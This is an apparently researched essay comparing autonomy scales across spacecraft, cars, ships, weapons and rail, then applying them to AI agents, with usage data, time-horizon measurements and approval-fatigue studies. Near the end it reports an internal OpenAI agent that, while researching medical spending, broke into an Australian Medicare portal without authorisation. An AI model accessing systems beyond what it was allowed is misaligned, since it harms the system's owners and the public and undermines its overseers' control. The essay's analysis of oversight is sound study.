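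A space engineer would care less about the joystick than about the link failure, because ECSS defines autonomy by what a craft can manage without the ground for a given period. Responding to other vessels with stored procedures would probably be E3. The engineer would also want to know how long the ship can wait, which neither a shipping degree nor a road level includes. If holding position burns 40 litres of fuel an hour and the ship reserves 2,000 litres for it, the ship can wait 50 hours.

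Arming the ship or running it as a warship changes which rules apply to it, but not how well it avoids a ferry. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, so it has no category for the ship until someone fits a gun. The gun is semi-autonomous if the operator picks each target, and autonomous if software picks targets while the link is down. In the second case, it doesn't qualify for the exemption for operator-supervised defences because nobody is supervising it. IMO's new Code no longer applies if a navy runs the ship as a warship.

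The scales differ in more than their variables:

| Scale | What it rates | What varies | Fallback | Who assigns the level | What follows from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECSS, 2025 | An uncrewed spacecraft | The kind of instruction it can work from, with time limits set separately | Safe mode, until the ground starts the return | The mission's planners | Requirements for the builder |
| J3016, 2021 | One driving feature | Which parts of driving the system performs | A person up to Level 3, the system above it | The manufacturer | Nothing by itself, though some laws use the levels |
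| IMO's degrees, 2018 | A ship, at one point in its voyage | Where the people in control are, and whether seafarers are on board | Not graded | Governments reviewing treaties | A list of treaty rules to clarify |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | A weapon system | Who selects the target | Stop, or get further input from an operator | The Pentagon | Senior review, or an exemption |

The differences in the fallback column make it especially hard to convert between the scales. For cars, the fallback helps to set the level. Every spacecraft needs a safe mode, whatever its level. IMO's degrees don't cover the fallback, so a Degree Three ship may have excellent software for handling a lost link or none at all.

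### How much physics explains

Physical constraints are the obvious explanation for these differences. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, while a driver sits within reach of the wheel. A ship may be a day from the nearest tug, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

Military drones, however, have at least three kinds of autonomy scale, so physics alone doesn't determine which kind a machine gets. Clough graded what the aircraft could do, NATO's standard graded how much access a control station had to it, and the Pentagon's directive sorts weapons by who picks the target. Ships also have more than one scale. Lloyd's Register graded the software's share of decisions two years before IMO listed its degrees of autonomy.

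Very different machines have also ended up with nearly the same scale. The *Autonomous Capability Framework*, written for construction machinery by the British transport research organisation TRL, compares scales from many industries and describes two mining companies' levels as similar to SAE's. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, applied the SAE levels to drones, changing little more than the wording, although a drone can't pull over and stop as a car can.

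Railways provide better evidence for the physical explanation. The International Electrotechnical Commission grades metro and rail systems from 0 to 4:

| Grade | Starting and stopping the train | Closing the doors | Handling disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, by sight, without automatic protection | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver, with automatic protection | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Automatic | Driver | Driver |
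| 3 | Automatic | Attendant | Attendant |
| 4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

The five railway grades, all already in use, don't include operating limits. TRL finds this reasonable because a metro runs in well-defined surroundings and is unlikely to leave them just by moving. A self-driving car can drive out of the city centre it was designed for, so its maker has to write down the kind of limits that rails impose on a metro.

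Farm machinery may be another case of this. The tractor maker Case IH puts cooperation between machines at the second of its five levels, whereas Clough's ten-level scale for drones doesn't include coordination until level 5. TRL suggests that farm sites are more tightly controlled and have a smaller range of equipment.

Physics therefore seems to explain what engineers could leave out of a scale better than what they chose to grade. Railway engineers could ignore operating limits, for example, but space engineers had to account for time without contact.

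### Who wrote the scale, and what for

Who wrote each scale largely explains the last two columns of the comparison. SAE International is an engineering society with no power to inspect cars, so the manufacturer assigns the level, and the level has no automatic consequences. Space agencies buy spacecraft and can put requirements in the contract. The Pentagon wrote its directive for its own officials and left the decision with them.

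But one body can produce quite different schemes. The IMO endorsed four degrees of autonomy in 2018, then adopted a Code without them in 2026. Different bodies can also share a scheme, as SAE and BASt largely do.

In 2012, researchers in SESAR, the European programme for modernising air traffic management, published a taxonomy based on the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. It had six levels for acquiring information, six for analysing it, seven for deciding and nine for acting. The researchers refused on principle to give any system an overall level. Yet SESAR's 2020 master plan reduced the taxonomy to six overall levels and combined it with SAE's. According to TRL, the shorter version was for readers who were not experts in automation.

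The programme and the aircraft had stayed the same, but the scale now served a different purpose. This third explanation also accounts for why IMO changed its mind. Governments reviewing a treaty needed to know whether anyone was on board, while a flag state certifying a ship needs to know who or what performs each function. The Pentagon needs only a threshold to decide which weapons go to senior officials. Carmakers sell features, so it makes sense that a standard for describing their products rates features.

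A scale's purpose doesn't explain everything, though. Engineers can use both the railway grades and the ECSS standard to specify a system before anyone builds it. Physics explains why the railway grades are mainly about what staff do, while the space standard is about what happens when a spacecraft is out of contact.

The three explanations work less well for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Its 2024 guidance divides AI systems into those that assist a person (Level 1), those that work in a team with a person (Level 2) and advanced automation (Level 3). The level helps determine how much a developer has to prove. The Pentagon's directive also decides how much scrutiny a system receives, but with one threshold and a list of exemptions, so purpose doesn't explain the difference in form. Neither does the type of body, since both are public authorities that approve systems. Physics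 doesn't help much either. EASA's levels describe how people and AI share authority rather than the fallback, even though an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

Scales can also outlast their original purpose. SAE adopted BASt's legal categories as product terms, and California later made them part of its permit rules. Nobody redrew the list for these new uses, which suggests that a scale's purpose doesn't determine its form.

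Imitation probably explains why nobody did. Using a familiar list, as Baker and Phillips's spacecraft levels do, saves readers from learning a new one, but it applies assumptions about cars to machines they don't fit.

The job a scale is meant to do accounts for more of the divergence than physics or its authors' powers, because it can explain why the same organisation graded the same machines in two different ways. Physics narrows the choice of variable, and the authors' powers largely determine who assigns the level.

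### The case against levels, and the replies

The scales may also have diverged because there was never a single property to measure. *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) makes this argument using a distinction that Johnson, a co-author, had helped to draw between self-sufficiency (a machine's competence) and self-directedness (its freedom). People over-trust a machine that has more freedom than it can handle and under-use one that has less. For example, NASA was so worried about the cost of failure that it had a large team of engineers micromanage its early Mars rovers, which left some of the rovers' abilities unused.

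The supply ship could have both problems in one afternoon. While the link works, the ship's collision-avoidance software does nothing, even if it would do the job better than a tired operator. When the link drops, the software has complete freedom to act just when nobody can check it. Neither a high nor a low autonomy level would describe this well.

Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels encourage designers to think a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest. Canellas and Haga see the same mistake in cars and call it "leftover allocation", because designers automate whatever they can and leave the remainder to the driver. They compare a Level 2 driver to someone in a two-person team whose partner has all the instructions. This person may have to finish the job at any moment, without warning, and takes all the blame if the team fails.

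In a 2018 paper, David Kaber, who had developed a scale with Mica Endsley in the 1990s, accepted many of the criticisms but wanted to improve levels instead of abandoning them. *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (Kaber, 2019) summarises the proposal that each level should come with a description of how people respond to it, including their performance, workload and grasp of the situation, when things go normally and when they don't. According to EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber's version of Level 3 would give the person more to do than SAE's does, particularly in navigation and monitoring.

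The journal published Kaber's paper with a set of replies. Jamieson and Skraaning wrote the harshest, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They doubted that more detail would help, since the existing levels predicted so little. They reexamined the 18 experiments behind Onnasch and colleagues' finding that people do worse when a higher degree of automation fails. Only four had used participants who weren't students.

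Jamieson and Skraaning added their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators to those four. One of the five studies found a strong positive correlation between routine performance and the degree of automation, one found a strong negative correlation, and three found none. Only one study, of air traffic controllers, reported what happened when people had to take back control, and it found no relationship with the degree of automation.

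The five studies weaken the case for applying the laboratory result to a ship's bridge or a cockpit, and they make it hard to defend using levels to predict how trained people will perform. They can't show that the effect is absent among professionals, especially since only one measured it directly.

Some practitioners had already given up on levels. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration about airlines that had trained pilots to use a fixed hierarchy of levels. Several of the airlines dropped it after some experience, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations that can't be ranked in a single order. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

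Defenders of levels mostly want to change how people use them. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns. Endsley, in *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, sets a level for each function and lets it change over time. Sheridan's reply was more resigned. EE World Online quotes the view that a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective" and that design will still depend largely on experience and trial and error.

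Engineers at Airbus Defence and Space took up the idea of separate levels. Ruscio, Metge and colleagues (2024), in *The General Automation Level Allocation (GALA) Framework*, rate each task from 0 to 5 at each of the four stages. Their example is software that helps air traffic controllers put arriving aircraft in order:

| Stage | Level | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 3 | The software gathers and filters data by criteria that the controller can change |
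| Analysing it | 5 | The software calculates the sequence and the arrival times |
| Deciding | 2 | The software suggests that an aircraft lose two minutes, and the controller approves or chooses something else |
| Acting | 0 | The controller gives the instructions to the crew |

The software does nearly all the arithmetic and none of the talking to pilots, so an average of 2.5 would wrongly suggest that it does about half of everything. Ruscio and colleagues were still validating the framework, so it is not yet clear whether their levels predict performance any better than the older ones.

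The critics' evidence matters most when a designer uses levels to predict how people will behave, and less when a level assigns a duty. Drivers have to watch the road at Level 2 but not at Level 3 because the standard defines the levels that way. Experiments can't refute that definition, but can only show whether drivers are able to do what it requires.

### Are the scales converging?

Recent texts from several industries seem to be converging on the same headings: functions, operating limits, fallback and override. The clearest example is the maritime Code in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). The Code has separate sections on operating limits, the fallback state, modes of operation and human oversight, and its chapter on navigation has a section on override. The U.S. Coast Guard (2026) describes the Code in terms of "key functions and systems" rather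 than degrees of autonomy.

The space standards body ECSS moved in a similar direction in 2025, when it dropped its two fault levels and required ground controllers to be able to switch each autonomous function on and off. United Nations rules for cars require manufacturers to describe operating limits, and the Pentagon's 2025 testing guidebook recommends certifying systems for particular tasks.

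The European Defence Agency (EDA) wants a common taxonomy for land, air and sea built on "autonomy as a function", so that a system could be fully autonomous for one task and supervised for another. This would suit an armed version of the supply ship, because the classification could show that software steers the ship but a person chooses the gun's targets. An EDA action plan from January 2024 includes work on a taxonomy. But EDA's published argument for it contains no levels, no list of functions and no test for telling "supervised" from "fully autonomous", so two countries could adopt it and still describe the same ship differently.

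Construction is perhaps the best evidence of convergence, because TRL could choose freely among other industries' methods when it designed the construction framework. After comparing them, it graded machines separately on how they observe, understand, decide and act, and added operating limits and a heading for responsibility and fallback. People at its industry workshops scored the framework 4 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.9 for usefulness. These scores show that the framework appealed to potential users, but they don't show whether different users would give the same excavator the same rating.

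But TRL kept numbered levels within each stage, and single-number scales haven't disappeared elsewhere. ECSS still has its E levels, SAE's list hasn't changed since 2021, and Baker and Phillips proposed their six levels for spacecraft only last year. Engineers and regulators seem to be moving towards profiles, which describe a system by several separate properties. People who write for outsiders keep returning to one number, and SESAR has used both approaches.

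The scales often have different rules under the same headings. IMO sets separate limits for a ship and for each of its systems, whereas SAE's limits apply to a single feature. Override can be immediate in a Level 3 car and delayed in a Level 4 car, while on a spacecraft it mostly means switching functions off in advance. The ship rules may also change again, since work on the mandatory version is due in 2028 and will draw on experience with the voluntary one, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*.

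Under the shared headings, a record for the unarmed supply ship might look like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Functions | The operator ashore steers and avoids collisions, and software does both if the link fails |
| Operating limits | The route between the islands, in waves of up to 2 metres |
| Fallback | Go to the waiting area and hold position for up to 50 hours |
| Override | The operator can take control whenever the link is working |

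A car engineer, a harbour official and a space engineer could all understand this record, but none of their scales would cover everything in it.

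## The scales proposed so far for AI agents

Researchers who grade AI agents have faced the same choice between one number and a profile, and have tried both. They must also decide what to rate, since an agent's tools, job and degree of supervision can change within hours. Some proposals grade the user's role, some grade the agent's properties or the settings in its code, and some measure what people let the agent do.

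Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, mainly ranked AI systems by performance and breadth, but it also included an early list of autonomy levels. These ran from no AI through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, notes that this use of "agent" differs from the term's historical definition and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. In Morris and colleagues' scheme, more capable models make higher levels of autonomy possible, but people still have to decide whether to use those levels. Later proposals differ over how far to separate what an agent can do from what people permit it to do.

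### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates autonomy from capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. By this definition, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy than a highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action.

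Each level is named for the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on capability, Feng and colleagues use the same model, tools and request at every level. The request is for a report on how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user, while the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | Directs everything |
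| L2 | Collaborator | Both, for example with the agent reading papers and the user analysing data | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent, which asks for the user's views along the way | Can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent, which asks only for log-ins, approvals or help when stuck | Approves or refuses |
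| L5 | Observer | The agent | Can read its logs and switch it off |

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" places OpenAI's Operator, which works in a web browser, at L2, and says the "copilot" metaphor used for products such as Microsoft Copilot fits L1. Its role names describe the user, which can confuse readers who know the DeepMind list, where the consultant is the AI.

Feng and colleagues want developers to choose a level deliberately instead of treating more autonomy as progress. L1 suits high-stakes work, L2 can help users keep their skills, and L4 suits jobs with many small decisions. They see a case for L5 where the user would only introduce errors, or where the agent can't affect anything outside a closed test environment.

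The levels are close to Sheridan and Verplank's list. L4 resembles that list's level 5, where the computer acts only if a person approves, but no level matches its level 6, where the computer acts unless a person stops it. An agent that writes "I'll publish this at five o'clock unless you object" therefore doesn't clearly belong at L4 or L5.

They also allow the user to be another AI, because agents increasingly give work to other agents. A company could then truthfully describe 50 worker agents as L1, the lowest level, even if the operator directing them was an L5 agent and no person was involved.

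Under SAE's standard, the carmaker's intention determines the level. Feng and colleagues would instead have a third party, such as the UK AI Security Institute, certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The certificate would apply only to particular tools and a particular environment, much as an SAE level must be stated with its operating limits. The developer would submit an "autonomy case" with evidence that the agent stays at or below that level, and would have to renew the certificate after adding a significant tool.

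The proposed test, called assisted evaluation, starts with the agent working alone. If it reaches a pass mark, it is L5. If it fails, a standby user gives it L4 help, such as approvals, then L3 help, and so on until it passes. An agent that completes 70% of the tasks alone and 85% with approvals is L5 if the pass mark is 60% and L4 if the pass mark is 80%.

The test therefore seems to measure capability, which the definition left out. It finds how little help an agent can manage with, whereas a certificate has to show that the agent will stop and ask. A reckless agent that never asks and fails most of its tasks would get a low level, even if its owner let it run all night. Feng and colleagues describe these as early ideas, and the test needs the most work.

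### Four scores for one agent

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think regulators need to know more than how independently an agent works. They score it from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much it can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They scored four systems themselves:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
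|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo and Claude the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo can only place stones in a game, while Claude can operate a browser. They score autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately because each bears on a different decision. Autonomy affects how closely someone should watch the agent, and efficacy affects how much harm it could do. Complex goals make it harder to check whether the agent did what its user wanted. Generality affects whether rules for one sector are enough.

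The result resembles ALFUS, which scored military robots on several axes. The autonomy column, however, adapts the SAE levels, with an important change to Level 4. A Level 4 car that reaches its limits must get to a safe stop by itself. At level 4 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's column, the agent does everything "in certain circumstances", and its principal, the person or system it works for, provides oversight outside them. That is closer to a Level 3 car, whose driver takes over on request.

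Efficacy combines the agent's degree of control with the kind of environment it works in:

| Agent's control | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Below the top row, each score adds 1, 2 or 3 points for control to 0, 1 or 2 points for the environment. Complete control of a computer game therefore scores the same as slight control of physical machinery. The ALFUS group met the same problem when it considered adding its scores. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the matrix as a rough guide and suggest that it might also need to include speed, scale and reversibility.

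A bigger problem is that the columns don't cover software agents that act directly on digital systems. In a mediated environment, an agent affects the world only through people who act on its output, and in a physical one, it handles tangible objects. An agent that deletes a company's customer database does neither. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recognise that Claude can act directly through other software, but still treat its environment as primarily mediated.

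### Reading autonomy from the code

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) rates an agent by inspecting its code instead of running it. Tests can be expensive, and an agent may do damage during one. Code inspection avoids both problems and could eventually cover thousands of open-source projects.

They examined the code that passes messages between the AI model, its tools and the user. Their pilot covered applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents, and scored five attributes:

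| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | A container that protects the host computer | Free access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | Flexible, with a limit on rounds | Flexible, with no limit |
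| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

Some scores come almost directly from one line of code. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input has the values "always", "terminate" and "never", which correspond to the three scores for the human in the loop.

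Three researchers scored ten applications. All ten had logs, eight could run any code, and seven got the highest score for not consulting the user. The researchers' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.64 overall, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.65 for scores on the human in the loop but only 0.30 for scores on actions.

Raters probably agreed on actions more often than the low kappa of 0.30 suggests. Eight of the ten applications ended up with the same score, so raters guessing in those proportions would agree 68% of the time. A kappa of 0.30 would then mean that they agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for the human in the loop gives about 84%. Both figures are rough because they assume that the individual ratings had the same spread as the final ones.

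Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't show how an agent and its user interact. Cihon and colleagues concede much of this. In some applications, one agent talks to the user while several others work unseen, so evidence of human involvement in the code may reveal little about who supervises the work. They also wonder whether an agent that asks for approval after trying several tools is more autonomous than one that asks after every mouse click.

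Cihon and colleagues draw on both SAE and ALFUS, but their five attributes leave out fallback, which helps determine SAE's levels. They plan to add it later and expect to need other methods, because much of what happens after a failure depends on the model and on how people deploy it. Leaving it out allows an outsider to do the scoring, provided the developer lets them see the code. In the pilot, most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, so whoever writes a framework partly decides how autonomous other people's agents will be.

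### One coding agent on two of the proposals

A developer asks a coding agent to repair the payment page of an online shop. The agent edits the code and tests it for up to 30 rounds without help. It works in a container and needs approval only to publish the repair. The developer can follow its progress on a dashboard. Small changes to this invented agent affect its ratings differently:

| Version of the agent | Feng and colleagues | Cihon and colleagues |
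|---|---|---|
| As described | L4 | Actions higher; environment, orchestration and human in the loop middle; observability lower |
| Moved out of the container, with free access to the developer's computer and the internet | L4 | Environment rises to higher |
| Back in the container, publishing without approval, though the developer can take over at any time | Near L5 for how seldom it asks, but L2 for how the user can intervene | Human in the loop rises to higher |

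Moving the agent out of the container gives it access to the developer's private files, but it stays at L4 because the developer is still an approver. The agent would need a new certificate because its environment had changed, though the new one could name the same level.

Once the agent no longer needs approval, the user roles don't describe this developer. At L5 the user can only watch or switch the agent off, but this developer can do more. In Feng and colleagues' levels, an agent that asks less also gives its user less control, yet it is easy to build an agent that never asks for approval but always yields when the user intervenes.

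Cihon and colleagues' scores handle the missing approval better, but they don't include whether a person can take over from the agent, so an agent with a dashboard and a stop button could score the same as one with only a dashboard.

### What people allow in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes agents in actual use. The company analysed whole sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, and 998,481 separate tool calls that customers' own systems made through its models. A tool call is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. The sessions show how long an agent worked. The tool calls cover more kinds of work, but the company couldn't link them into sequences.

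Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly.

The study also covers supervision:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions in advance | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
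| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% for users with about 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users |
| Tool calls with some human involvement | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones |
| Tool calls that seemed irreversible | 0.8% |

Anthropic attributes the first two rows to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each step. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that these users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Claude also limited its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

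The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the figures for involvement are upper limits. All the data come from one company's models, and nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering.

Claude also rated groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and autonomy. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy but 1.7 for risk. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy but 4.8 for risk, which suggests that neither score can replace the other.

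Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy comes from the model, the user and the product together, so tests before release can't fully describe it. It advises governments against requiring a person to approve every action, since this would slow work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells the product. Its figures show that experienced users prefer to work without approving every action, but not that this prevents more harm.

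The turn lengths resemble the periods without contact in the older ECSS space standard. However, ECSS specifies how long a spacecraft must be able to operate without contact, while Anthropic measured how long agents actually worked before stopping. Anthropic's figures are also becoming dated. A later Anthropic report, which covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, says the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025.

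### Why a five-hour task is not five hours alone

These run lengths differ from the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, though people often confuse the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task that an agent should complete in half of its attempts. Task length here means the time a human expert takes, not the time the agent runs.

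METR times people on software tasks, runs the agent on each task six times, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t and the horizon is h, the predicted chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. With b = 1 and a horizon of 5 hours, the agent would have a 20% chance on a 20-hour task.

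METR says the horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running for a long time doesn't lengthen the horizon either, since a thousand one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks.

The horizon measures what a model can do without help, so it doesn't measure how much independence anyone has permitted. Setting a coding agent to ask before each edit would cut its turns to seconds but leave the model's horizon unchanged. Even so, Cihon and colleagues list task length among earlier autonomy scales, with levels from a few minutes to a month. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead treat it as a possible measure of goal complexity, which seems more accurate.

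The best public models probably now have a time horizon above 16 hours. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly 5 hours in late 2025. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons over 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original plot showed horizons doubling every four months and that its November update added much longer tasks. At that rate, a 5-hour horizon in December 2025 would be about 40 hours now, though this is an extrapolation.

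Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the November update, warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR (2026) had earlier estimated that its choice of tasks alone could often shift a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that changing the assumptions about how long tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10% but could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

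The same multiple of human time can represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rose between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons measured on software tasks may also be a poor guide to performance on work that needs judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

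Anthropic compared Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly 5 hours with its longest turns, then about 42 minutes, and suggested that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle. It cautioned that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The horizon is based on how long tasks take a person, while turns are timed by how long the agent works, and this difference could account for most of the gap. An agent that works six times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 50 minutes. The longest turns also grew steadily and didn't jump when Anthropic released a new model, which is better evidence of unused capability.

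### Newer lists and official guidance

Most of the newer proposals rearrange older ones. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. That rule would impose unnecessary controls on the harmless calculator agent. It could also be too lenient at L4, because Feng and colleagues warn that an L4 agent that can earn money after one easy approval is about as risky as an L5 agent that needs no approval.

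*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) builds levels AL0 to AL4 from four dimensions of authority and relates them to Parasuraman and colleagues' stages. Even if each dimension had only two settings, they would allow 16 combinations, so five levels can cover every case only if authority moves from people to AI in a fixed order.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) adapts the car levels, keeping the range from 0 to 5. At level 3, an agent decides when to return control to a person. Level 0 is equivalent to hard-coding a task, so a script that runs unattended for a year has no autonomy on this scale. Cihon and colleagues would give the same script their highest score for never consulting a user.

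*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applies Shao and colleagues' five-step scale of human agency to 250,000 conversations. The steps run from the AI handling a task alone to continuous human involvement. The middle step is an equal partnership "outperforming either alone", but a transcript can't show how well the person or the AI would have done without the other.

Governments have so far tended to set limits rather than define numbered levels of autonomy. The European Union's AI Act refers to varying levels of autonomy without listing them. In January 2026, Singapore published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI as guidance for organisations that deploy agents (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The law firm CMS describes it as a best-practice guide (*Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*).

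According to FutureCIO, a technology news site, Singapore's framework advises organisations to choose suitable uses for agents, limit their autonomy and their access to tools and data, and define when a person must approve an action. For the online shop, that could mean denying the coding agent access to customer records and requiring approval before it publishes. The shop's owner could do both without deciding whether the agent was L4 or L5.

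## What a general-purpose agent does to each industry's measure

The owner of the online shop can limit an agent's access without a scale. But the owner still has to decide how often to check its work, what should happen if it gets stuck, who is responsible for it and which actions need approval. Space engineers, carmakers, shipping regulators and armed forces have each spent years on one of these problems, and some of their answers also apply to agents.

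### Space: from time without contact to time without review

An agent in a data centre never passes behind the Sun. Its owner can usually reach it in under a second, so contact is rarely the constraint. The owner's attention is. Suppose an agent takes one action every five seconds and its owner checks it every half hour. Between checks it takes

1,800 s ÷ 5 s = 360 actions

that nobody reviews. If the owner spent ten seconds on each, reading them would take an hour, and the agent would take another 720 in the meantime.

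Time without review is therefore the closest equivalent of a spacecraft's time without contact, and it makes sense to count it in actions as well as minutes. The kind of action matters too. In Anthropic's study of agent use, 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. At that rate, about three of the 360 would seem irreversible, and an owner could easily check those if software could reliably pick them out.

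Requiring approval for every action does little to close the gap in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6% of cases). They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

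An automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But low stakes don't easily explain why the testers got worse as they handled more requests.

People may pay more attention to fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may also give people more to disagree about, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

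### The Medicare breach: acting and being found out

Spacecraft controllers can find out what the craft did once they regain contact, but an agent's developer can have its records the whole time and still not know what it did.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament:

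| Date in Australia | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from another health agency, then breaks into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI has recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Government staff find the email | 84 |
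| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |

The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI waited about four weeks to tell the government because it wanted to give a full account, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). The company also said its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff. Earlier detection would have shortened the first 54 days, but the next 29 depended on when OpenAI decided to tell the government.

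A description of an agent therefore needs to state how long the agent can act before its supervisor reviews it and how long the people it affects may take to find out. Space engineers had little need for the second figure, because a probe's mistakes mostly harm its own mission.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says the unauthorised access happened during internal training and evaluation. A scheme that certified only released products would have missed this agent.

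### Cars: a fallback for work that nobody could finish by hand

Someone who takes over from an agent after a week may have to understand that week's work, whereas a driver who takes over a car has to understand the traffic around it.

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes about 64 copies of Claude running at the peak. In 11 days they saved 6,778 sets of changes, roughly one every 2.3 minutes, and added about a million lines. Reading those lines at one per second would take about 280 hours, more than the 264 hours in 11 days.

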